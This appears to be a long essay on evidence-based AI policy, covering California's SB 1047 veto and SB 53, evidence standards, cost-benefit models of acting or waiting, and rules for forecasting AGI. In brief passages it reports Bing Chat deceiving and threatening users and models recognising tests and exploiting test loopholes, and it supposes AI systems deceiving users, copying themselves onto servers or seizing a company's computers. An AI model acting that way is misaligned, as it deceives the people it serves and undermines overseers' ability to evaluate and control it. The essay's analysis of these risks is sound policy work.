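The bill applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to expensive modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm". In AGORA's archived text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), this includes mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

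Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a protocol for testing and managing its dangers. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and could not have punished employees who reported dangers.

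If a violation led to death, injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It therefore included a test of marginal risk, which Casado later made his condition for any new AI rule.

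Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, and several colleagues urged Newsom to reject SB 1047. In a letter quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), they told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties or help to create weapons. In Brice's *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (2024), Casado objected mainly that the bill made developers liable. He called it the worst of the hundreds of AI bills then before American legislatures for that reason. He thought developer liability might be worth adopting for AI, but that it would break with 30 to 40 years of software policy. He also said that a venture capitalist "should not drive the conversation", but admitted that he had done so.

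In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that it might need its own law if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of the trajectory of AI capabilities. Analyzing a trajectory involves projecting beyond existing data, so he was asking for well-founded extrapolation as well as observation.

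He mainly objected that the bill selected models by size and ignored how people used them. It would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, and he warned that smaller, specialised models "may emerge" that are just as dangerous. This is a reasonable criticism of the threshold, but it is also speculation about models that did not yet exist. If he was right about the smaller models, the bill would also have failed to cover some dangerous ones.

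### A high standard for committal policy

Five days before the veto of SB 1047, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a short statement on how evidence should guide AI law. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of those risks might do more harm than good. They also found no solid evidence behind the computing thresholds in existing American and European rules, and SB 1047 used the same kind of threshold.

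They did not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be. A ban on releasing a model is presumably highly committal, while a duty to report an incident is presumably not. SB 1047 contained both, so a reader could take the statement as an argument against the whole bill or only part of it.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to seek more transparency from developers, possibly including a registry of capable models, and to set up a system of early warnings "as soon as possible". Their reason was that much more powerful and risky models were likely to appear soon, but they offered little support for this forecast beyond the rapid pace of progress.

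Their most useful proposal is a blueprint that matches conditions to responses in advance. Suppose someone repeats the laboratory trial with beginners, and most of those who have a chatbot complete the core tasks. The blueprint might then require developers to restrict what their models explain about viruses, and require companies selling DNA to screen every order. Legislators could vote for this rule today whether they expect that result next year or never.

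Casper and colleagues call the statement's milestones "unworkably vague". The first milestone is a taxonomy of risks, and they point out that a detailed one already existed. If nobody can say what counts as reaching a milestone, opponents of regulation can always claim that researchers haven't reached it.

In July 2025, all seventeen members of the group and three others made more specific proposals. They recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, encourage testing before release, and protect outside researchers who look for faults in good faith. They acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. They also noted that health policy generally relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. Ely and Szentes's model of self-promoting machines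 would therefore carry some weight as evidence in economic policy but very little in health policy.

### How the evidence is biased

A high standard of evidence is fair only if researchers have an equal chance of finding each kind of danger. Casper and colleagues argue that researchers do not have an equal chance, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes deceived or threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it, so other developers could not learn from them.

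Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group, and developers can train it to stop. The model may still describe that group in subtly different language than it uses for others, which is harder to detect and to link to any harm.

A system can also have a good record despite a high risk of failure. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* had made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and that this record had led engineers to neglect safety warnings. But nine safe flights are weak evidence of low risk. If each flight had a 28% chance of ending in disaster, there would still be a 5% chance of nine safe flights in a row, since 0.72⁹ is about 0.05. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that the yearly risk is low, especially because the systems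 change from year to year.

The people who do the research also matter. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found that 100 influential machine-learning papers emphasized performance far more often than users' rights or ethical principles. Technology companies employ many of the researchers and fund many others. Five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement had company ties that it did not list, including ties to some companies that AI laws might affect. The signatories should have listed these ties, but the omission doesn't make their argument wrong, and Casado's investments don't make his wrong either.

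Some biases work in the other direction. An organisation that raises money to study AI disasters has a reason to find signs of them, and dramatic incidents get more attention than uneventful use. So the available evidence may exaggerate some dangers and miss others. This is a reason to seek better evidence, but it does not by itself show that AI is more dangerous than it appears.

### Rules that produce information

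Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two types. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to go ahead with a process rule that brings in information.

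This answers much of the case against SB 1047. The lack of evidence was a reason to hesitate over the bill's ban on release, but not over its audits or incident reports. Bommasani and colleagues could accept this distinction, given what they say about transparency.

Some process rules, however, would produce little evidence. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. That was a process rule because it governed how developers worked, but the public would have learned almost nothing from it. A legislator who cites missing evidence to justify a rule should therefore ask what evidence the rule would supply.

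Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for governments, including setting up public institutes to study AI risks, requiring developers to register their most advanced systems and report on outside risk assessments, and protecting whistleblowers. They argue that the benefits of registration greatly outweigh the drawback that some companies will have to do unnecessary paperwork.

They also explain why voluntary disclosure is not enough. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a faulty design can later help an injured customer win in court. A company that investigates its own product carefully may therefore be worse off than one that does not. Requiring every developer to document its risks would remove the advantage of not investigating.

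Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its rivals, so that the documents don't become a formality. SB 1047 had a similar provision, under which a court could consider whether a developer's protocol was inferior to those for comparably powerful models. Casper and colleagues class their proposal as a process rule, but it involves more than paperwork, because a company may lose a lawsuit unless it matches its rivals' precautions. Casado's worry about liability therefore applies to it.

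They anticipate the objection that disclosure will lead to stricter laws later. They answer that if it does, the information will have persuaded legislators, and a democratic society should not be protected from information about what it consumes. That is right, as long as somebody in government can understand the information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) warns of information capture, in which companies use the volume and technical complexity of what they submit to gain control over a regulator's decisions. A disclosure law could make this worse if the government has no expert staff to read the disclosures.

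### The comparison with tobacco

Casper and colleagues' historical argument is more contentious. They say that industries facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all cast doubt on the science and then called for more research. They quote three sources without naming them and invite readers to guess who said what. One quotation is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one is from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one is from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, who helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of delay as its head of research and later turned against it. He called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

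The best reply is that delay was wrong on tobacco because the evidence already existed. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964, a year before the doctor testified, that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Asking for more evidence then meant ignoring many studies of people who had fallen ill. In 2024 no comparable evidence existed that AI models cause mass casualties, so Lofgren's sentence could be true even though it resembled a false one about tobacco. The quotations show that people ask for delay in similar words whether or not delay is justified.

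Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. Their list is biased in the opposite direction from the Pessimists Archive, and neither collection can show how often governments regret waiting for evidence.

Their example of the ozone layer holds up better against the reply. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it. They knew they could not prove it was coming, but also that proof might arrive too late. Their prediction was structured speculation that proved useful, and it led people to look for the damage. However, it rested on well-understood chemistry, much as the estimate for asteroids rests on physics, and nobody has a theory of that quality for the loss of control over AI.

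The AI industry also behaves differently from the tobacco industry. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* defends the comparison but concedes that some leaders of AI companies publicise the dangers of their own products. It suggests a cynical explanation, that these leaders may gain more control over their own regulation by presenting themselves as the only people able to solve the problem.

The part of the comparison that still holds concerns disclosure. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change while their internal reports predicted severe harm, so the important question was what they knew and had not published. AI companies also know things about their systems that outsiders do not, as METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic shows. The history therefore supports disclosure laws much more strongly than it supports a ban on releasing models.

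### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a dilemma for governments. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared or even "make mitigation impossible".

The report's second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), calls this the "evidence dilemma" and adds that early action can entrench measures that do not work. It makes no policy recommendations. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were in the writing group and Narayanan was an adviser, though the report does not necessarily represent their individual views.

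The dilemma arises because AI capabilities change within months, while evidence of their effects on society takes longer to collect and assess, as the laboratory trial with beginners showed. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for dangers that may arise from future capabilities they have to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies.

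Waiting may not bring clearer evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Test performance before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. If tests become less informative as systems become more capable, a government that waits for a conclusive test could wait indefinitely.

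One response is to work on some risks now and defer others until there is more evidence about the capabilities they depend on, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes. That evidence may show that a worry was unfounded or suggest a better remedy. But deferral is safe only if safety research speeds up along with AI, so that people still foresee a danger before it arrives. The assumption that it will is also a forecast, and anyone who defers a risk should say how they will check it.

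Another response is to borrow methods from industries that must anticipate disasters as well as learn from them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends techniques used in nuclear safety and aircraft control, such as working through scenarios and estimating the probability of each failure. However, engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of thousands of valves, and few parts of AI systems have a comparable record. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), calls on policymakers to require developers of advanced AI to report information that would help researchers. The dilemma is less severe if a government can obtain better evidence instead of just acting or waiting.

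### Coercion and Pascal's wager

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments must give reasons for restrictions because, in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to a ban on AI research that rests on someone's private estimate of doom. It is a weaker objection to a duty to disclose, which restricts developers less and which a government can justify without any estimate. People who think extinction absurd may still want to know whether a company has tested its product. The principle also leaves out the people a developer puts at risk, who can reasonably reject the developer's controversial belief that the product is safe.

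The other objection concerns very large stakes. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God even if God probably does not exist, because an eternity of happiness outweighs anything they might give up. Some people reason the same way about extinction. They count everyone who might ever live, which makes the loss almost unlimited, so even a tiny probability of extinction outweighs every other concern.

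The calculation fails if the loss is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so a 10% risk counts the same as a one-in-a-billion risk. Restrictions on AI might also have some tiny chance of causing extinction, for example by preventing a defence against a pandemic. Restricting AI and leaving it unrestricted then both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation cannot show which is better.

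Even when extinction is counted as a finite loss, a small probability of it can imply drastic policies. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, which, multiplied by 8 billion people, gives about 30 million expected deaths. The experts' median of 3% gives 240 million. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a government that took such figures seriously would consider stopping AI development.

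But large stakes alone do not make an argument Pascalian. If engineers had good reason to think an aeroplane had a 3% chance of crashing, nobody would call grounding it a Pascal's wager. Pascal's reasoning goes wrong when the probability is minute or has no basis, so this objection depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier objection that the probabilities are unreliable.

They advise governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better computer security, for example, protects hospitals from ordinary criminals whatever AI turns out to do. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk.

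A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if forecasts of existential risk are so unreliable, and suggested that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Both points are fair. A policy chosen only because it does some good if the risk is negligible may be far too weak if the risk is high.

### What it costs to act, wait or monitor

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that AI may cause a harm that would cost society 100, in billions of dollars, with probability *p*. The government has three options:

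- Act now. This costs 5 whether or not the harm is real, and prevents 80% of it. The expected cost is 5 + 20*p*.
- Wait. The government spends 5 only if the harm proves real, but by then it can prevent only 30%. The expected cost is *p* × (5 + 70), or 75*p*.
- Monitor. The government spends 1 on gathering information, which lets it respond sooner and prevent 60% if the harm proves real. The expected cost is 1 + *p* × (5 + 40), or 1 + 45*p*.

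| Probability of the harm | Act now | Wait | Monitor | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 0.75 | 1.45 | Wait |
| 5% | 6.0 | 3.75 | 3.25 | Monitor |
| 10% | 7.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | Monitor |
| 30% | 11.0 | 22.5 | 14.5 | Act now |

Waiting and monitoring cost the same when 75*p* = 1 + 45*p*, which gives a probability of about 3.3%. Monitoring and early action cost the same when 1 + 45*p* = 5 + 20*p*, which gives 16%. So waiting is cheapest below 3.3%, monitoring between 3.3% and 16%, and early action above 16%.

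Monitoring also helps a government that does not trust its own estimate of *p*. If it knows only that the probability is between 0 and 20%, early action could turn out 5 worse than the best choice if the harm was impossible, and waiting could turn out 6 worse if the probability was 20%. Monitoring is at most 1 worse than the best choice across that range. A government can therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the probabilities and still have a good reason to require information.

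But monitoring is worthwhile only if the information it produces is useful. Even a cheap disclosure law wastes money if nobody can use the reports. If monitoring raised the share of harm prevented from 30% to only 40%, its expected cost would be 1 + 65*p*, and at every probability one of the other two options would be cheaper.

The result also depends on what is lost by delay. If late action could prevent 80% of the harm, just as early action does, waiting would cost *p* × (5 + 20), or 25*p*. Early action would still cost 5 + 20*p*, which is 5 × (1 − *p*) more. Waiting would therefore cost less at any probability below 100%, because the government would pay for the remedy only if it needed it. Monitoring would have no advantage either, since acting sooner would prevent no more harm.

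That difference doesn't depend on the size of the harm. If the harm were a million instead of 100, early action would still be worse than waiting by 5 × (1 − *p*). This is another answer to Pascal's wager, because enormous stakes don't justify early action unless delay makes the harm harder to prevent. Anyone who asks for early action has to argue both that the danger is real and that delay would make it harder to prevent.

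The example assumes that the government learns the harm is real in time to act, and that early action causes no harm beyond its cost of 5. Cowen would dispute the second assumption, because he expects immense gains from AI that regulation might delay. If losing some of those gains raised the cost of early action to 20, and late action still cost 5, monitoring would remain cheaper than early action until the probability reached 76%.

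### The laws that followed the veto

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly, written while the bill was in committee, describes a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. Large developers of the most powerful models would have to publish a safety protocol, plus a transparency report for every model they released. The bill would also create a system for reporting critical incidents. It defined catastrophic risks as those causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

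The bill drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which covers disclosure, outside risk assessment, whistleblowers and the reporting of harmful events. One section covers evidence-based policymaking "beyond observed harms". Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the 2024 statement with Bommasani, co-led the group behind the report.

SB 53 follows the reasoning that Casper and colleagues share with the later work of Bommasani's group. It sets no safety standard but requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The opponents of SB 1047 had so far succeeded in defeating that bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. But Casado had wanted no new rules until researchers understood the marginal risk, and California adopted SB 53 while they were still arguing about that risk, without requiring anyone to show that an AI system had already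 killed 100 people.

Other governments had gone further. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven governments against their fifteen goals and judged that the European Union fully met nine, including internal risk assessments, monitoring after release and incident reports. The EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, also bans some uses of AI, so it combines both types of regulation. South Korea, whose law took effect in January 2026, met three goals. The United States and the United Kingdom each met one, by having a public institute that studies AI.

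None of the seven fully required an independent assessment of risks. This is a serious gap because a company that writes its own report decides what to test and how to describe the result. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk management remained voluntary.

SB 53 also leaves open what the state will do if a published report is alarming. A developer could truthfully report that it has no good way to manage some catastrophic risk, and the duty to disclose would not stop it from releasing the model. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint for responding to this kind of situation in 2024, but California has not tied such responses to the information it now collects.

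## Speculating with humility, and why data must follow

Legislators who have to act on a speculation, and researchers who have to decide whether to test it, need to know what it depends on and what evidence would count against it. A modest tone does not help them, because a writer can admit on every page that she may be wrong without giving readers a way to check.

### Seven rules

In practice, structured speculation comes down to seven rules. The table gives invented examples of breaking and keeping each one.

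| Rule | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| State the assumptions | "AI will soon do most bookkeeping." | "AI will do most bookkeeping by 2032 if agents keep improving at the present rate and tax offices accept their filings." |
| Keep "possible" apart from "probable" | "An AI could copy itself onto thousands of servers, so we should expect it to." | "An AI could copy itself onto thousands of servers. I don't know how likely that is." |
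| Give ranges | "AGI will arrive in 2031." | "I see an 80% chance that AGI, as I define it, will arrive between 2029 and 2055." |
| Consider rival scenarios | "Once AI writes all its own code, the rest follows." | "If experiments are the bottleneck, AI could write all its own code and progress would hardly speed up." |
| Name the observation that would change your mind | "If the system behaves well, it is hiding something." | "If examiners who can see its internal workings find no deception, I will halve my estimate." |
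| Set a date for checking | "Time will tell." | "I will publish a comparison with the results in January 2028." |
| Let confidence limit action | "This is only a guess, but governments should close every data centre." | "This is only a guess, so I am asking for incident reports, not a ban." |

Definitions often contain unstated assumptions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date by which machines would be able to outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, it was 2116. If a forecaster gives a date for "human-level AI" without saying which of these she means, readers can't tell which of two milestones, 69 years apart in the survey, she is predicting.

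People can also go wrong by trying too hard to be humble. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to erupt catastrophically in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's figure about 700 times too high. He has treated his ignorance as evidence that the eruption is fairly likely.

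The wording of a question can matter even more. titotal cites a survey in which college graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100. In a follow-up, researchers first gave them examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. At least one of these answers is far off. Anyone who wants an honest range could start by answering the question both ways.

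Forecasters should also say beforehand how late an event can come before they will count it as a miss. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a forum user, tdo (2025), posted METR's estimate in *tdko's Shortform* that the model had a time horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success. Another reader called this strong evidence against a curve from AI 2027 that reached four hours by the end of that year. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, at four hours. The curve was therefore too early, but only by a few months.

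Sarma and colleagues apply the last rule by matching each kind of action to a kind of evidence. They would base security measures on what AI systems have done in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it goes on sale. Help for displaced workers can wait for measured effects on jobs and wages, provided governments have already set up the funding and programmes. Support for research should continue whatever anyone believes about when AGI will arrive. The scheme is sensible, though the downsides of an action matter as much as the evidence for it.

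### The methods and their weaknesses

| Method | What forecasters do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Ask AI researchers for dates or probabilities | Wording shifts the answers by decades, and no expert has a record of predicting AGI |
| Crowd forecast or prediction market | Combine many forecasts and reward accuracy | A question that can be scored is usually narrower than what people mean by AGI |
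| Computing-power model | Estimate how much computing AGI needs and when developers will have it | Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude |
| Extrapolation | Extend a measured trend | The trend may break, and test scores may not reflect general ability |
| Scenario | Work out one course of events in detail | The detail does not show how likely it is |

Forecasts from computing-power models depend heavily on their inputs. Ajeya Cotra built the best-known of these models in 2020 and obtained a median date for transformative AI of around 2050. When later analysts put newer figures for computing power and algorithms into models of this type, they got dates around 2030.

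Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can check any of these methods against AGI until it arrives. They want more forecasts of milestones that are six to 24 months away, and independent teams that try to find flaws in the influential models. In the meantime, they trust specific dates least. They give more weight to the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, markets and models, because they regard these methods as independent. But they acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, so their errors may be correlated, which makes the agreement between methods weaker evidence than it appears.

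Sarma and colleagues mainly advise using forecasts as military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. This avoids much fruitless argument, but planners still have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and progress in AI will continue. They do not work out what would follow from a long stagnation, which is a serious omission in a review that recommends preparing for a range of futures.

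Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They found invented citations and outdated facts in the drafts, but at least one old error got through. The review repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts predicted AI no better than anyone else, without mentioning the spreadsheet mistake behind it.

### Three questions that divide forecasters

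Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about AGI to three questions:

- **Capability.** Will larger versions of today's AI systems be enough for AGI, or does it need new ideas?
- **Diffusion.** Once AGI exists, how fast will it change the economy?
- **Takeoff.** Once AI matches people at the most important intellectual tasks, how fast will it improve further?

They think the most useful evidence about capability will come from models that cost $10 billion or more to train. Both sides expect such models to score higher on existing tests, but they disagree about whether the models will also cope with problems unlike anything in their training.

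The speed of diffusion is harder to settle in advance. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, whereas factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they adopted electricity. AI's small economic effect so far is consistent with either slow diffusion or the early years of fast diffusion.

The best evidence about takeoff is how much AI research is done by AI systems and what difference this makes. Sarma and colleagues warn that a rising share of automated work does not by itself show that progress will accelerate, because if research is getting harder, companies may need more automation just to keep up their present pace.

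Forecasters who seem to contradict each other may be answering different questions. One who expects AGI by 2030 and another who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

### When will AI complete a month of work?

A forecast of when the best AI system will reach a time horizon of one working month can follow all seven rules. A working month is 167 hours (a working year of 2,000 hours divided by twelve). In May 2026 METR estimated the longest time horizon at 50% success to be "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. A cautious forecaster calculates the date using both the older doubling time of seven months and the more recent one of four.

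If the horizon starts at *h* hours and doubles every *d* months, it reaches 167 hours after

*d* × log₂(167 ÷ *h*) months

Counting from May 2026, this gives:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 hours | 1.6 | November 2026 | April 2027 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | mid-2027 | spring 2028 |
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | October 2027 | late 2028 |

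The central estimate is therefore between mid-2027 and spring 2028, and measurement uncertainty widens the range to November 2026 through late 2028. The calculation does not give a probability for that range, so a forecaster who says she is 80% sure of it is adding her own judgement about how likely each doubling rate is.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, without levelling off or speeding up.
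- METR's figure is a good starting point, although METR considered its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer than 16 hours.
- A trend measured on shorter tasks continues on tasks that take a month. Fithian's finding that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard is a reason for doubt.
- Companies go on developing and testing new models without a long pause.

The choice of tasks also matters. All the tasks behind the original trend involved software or research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI's abilities vary greatly between kinds of work. The estimates also changed when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of similar tasks, although most stayed within the earlier intervals.

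The success rate makes a larger difference. At 80% success, Naam's figure for Claude Mythos Preview is four hours, so a month of work is 5.4 doublings away. AI would reach it in early 2028 at the faster rate and mid-2029 at the slower one. Starting from the 16 minutes he calculated for real work inside OpenAI in October 2026, a month is 9.3 doublings away. AI would then reach it in late 2029 or early 2032, or later if that horizon keeps growing as slowly as he found. So the prediction that AI will do a month's work by 2028 could be true for METR's tasks but false for work in an office.

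This forecast does not imply mass unemployment. A system that fails half the time needs someone to check its work, and a job includes much that METR does not test, such as dealing with colleagues and deciding what to work on. The forecast also does not indicate whether such a system would be safe, since an AI that can work for a month could either follow instructions faithfully or deceive its users.

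The forecast fails if, by the end of 2028, no AI system can complete half of a new set of software tasks that each take skilled people about 167 hours. Someone would have to prepare that test well in advance. Timing three people on each of twenty such tasks would take five person-years of paid work.

The earliest date in the range has already passed. If the work week that Faisal reported from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues means 40 hours, the 55-hour starting point was probably too high. The central estimate of 16 hours in May was more accurate. It implies 45 hours in November at the faster rate and 29 at the slower one, and 40 is between them, closer to the faster. Going from 40 hours to a month of work takes 2.1 doublings. Counting from November, that would take until mid-2027 at the 3.6-month doubling time Faisal reports, or until early 2028 at seven months.

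Sarma and colleagues had made a similar forecast early in the year. They wrote that agents might manage weeklong projects by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration lasted, and by the late 2020s if the older trend held. The earlier date now looks right, but Faisal's figure is second-hand and has no interval.

### Why data must follow

Even a careful speculation becomes less reliable with every untested step. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Small errors in the estimates also compound, so if the true figure for each step is 90%, the result is 59%. Testing leaves fewer uncertain steps. Once data confirm two of the five, the remaining three, at 80% each, have a 51% chance of all being true. If data refute one step, the argument fails, although its conclusion might still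 be true for another reason.

Multiplying probabilities goes wrong when people ignore the links between steps. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by dividing the contest into six stages and giving Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was treating the stages as unrelated. A candidate who survives one stage may well be stronger than he had seemed. With a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each later one, Trump's overall chance would have been 16%. Silver could have raised his later figures after seeing the early results, which he could not have worked out in advance.

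Argument alone also often fails to produce agreement. In the 2022 tournament, months of paid debate changed few minds. METR's measurements at Anthropic seem to have had more effect. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off changed their minds after METR's report. Mowshowitz updated only slightly, because he had already expected something similar.

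Data do not always produce agreement either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AGI. They suggest that the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more results alone won't end the dispute. Forecasters should therefore say in advance what a result would mean. If two people agree beforehand that a certain score would favour one of them, they have less room to reinterpret it later.

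Finally, nobody can tell an unchecked speculation from a fixed belief. Suppose Ann and Ben both expect AGI by 2035. If progress stopped for three years, Ann would change her mind, but Ben would find an excuse not to. Until progress stops, or one of them says what would change their mind, they look alike. Ben may believe he is as open to evidence as Ann. A missed forecast lets other people see whether the forecaster revises anything.

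### Theory before experiment

Some critics say that theorising about AGI is worth very little until people can experiment on it. They compare it to guessing how a new family of drugs would affect the mind before anyone can make them. A year of trials might reveal whether the drugs make people kinder or more suspicious, which a century of thought would not. The critics would rather wait until a technology has begun to spread, when people could learn more from six months of study than from five years beforehand.

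The usual reply is that people use theory to choose which experiments to run. A chemist who can test 100 compounds a year would need 10,000 years to test a million candidates, so she needs some reason to start with one rather than another. Maxwell's experiment on gases and the trial with beginners in a laboratory both began with a conjecture that lacked good evidence.

Some data also become impossible to collect later, so somebody has to think of the question early enough to keep the records. METR's main evidence that Anthropic's pace had doubled was a series of test scores for the company's models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions that one of the unreleased models dates from 2022. Without scores for older models, there would have been no earlier pace to compare with. Similarly, no one can go back to 2019 and measure how fast researchers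 worked before they had language models.

The critics are still right that speculation should be kept in proportion. Theory developed long before any experiment can misjudge what the technology will be like. For example, safety methods designed for programs with hand-written rules may be of little use with language models, which learn from data. Early theory is most valuable when it leads to a test or to a record that people will need later, and a theorist who can offer neither has a weak case for funding that could pay for experiments. The critics' objection has lost some of its force for AI, though, because researchers now have capable systems to study.

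### When the decisive observation would be the catastrophe

The rules are hardest to apply to a claim such as "an AI that nobody can control will kill everyone", because nobody would be left to record the result. Researchers can instead look for partial indicators, which are observations that bear on the claim without settling it. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking five things: how well AI reasons about unfamiliar problems, how much AI research it does, its economic effects, spending on computing power, and skills with security implications, such as hacking.

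An indicator can be more informative when it is absent than when it is present. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that a certain AI system could take over a company's computers and keep control of them. She thinks any system able to do this could also finish a month-long software project, and that half of the systems unable to do it could finish the project too. If the system fails the project, her 4% falls to zero. If it succeeds, her estimate rises only to

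0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5) = 7.7%

So she would be considerably reassured if the system failed, but only mildly alarmed if it succeeded. The reassurance would apply only to that system, not to its successors. It would also hold only if she is right that the takeover requires the ability to finish the project, and if the test brings out everything the system can do.

Outsiders may not see the indicators in time, because any indicator based on public products will lag behind what companies already have. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace of progress had not changed apart from one jump, but that the internal models rule this out.

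Users' own reports are quicker to collect but less reliable. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with another model a few months earlier. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial in 2025 in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The trial shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. It does not show that the Anthropic staff are wrong, because the tools have improved greatly since then.

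Tests also become less useful as AI improves. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of METR's new judgment tasks. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative tests but said researchers need to do much more. Models are less likely to reach the ceiling of such tests quickly, but scoring them takes human judgment, so people can more easily dispute the results.

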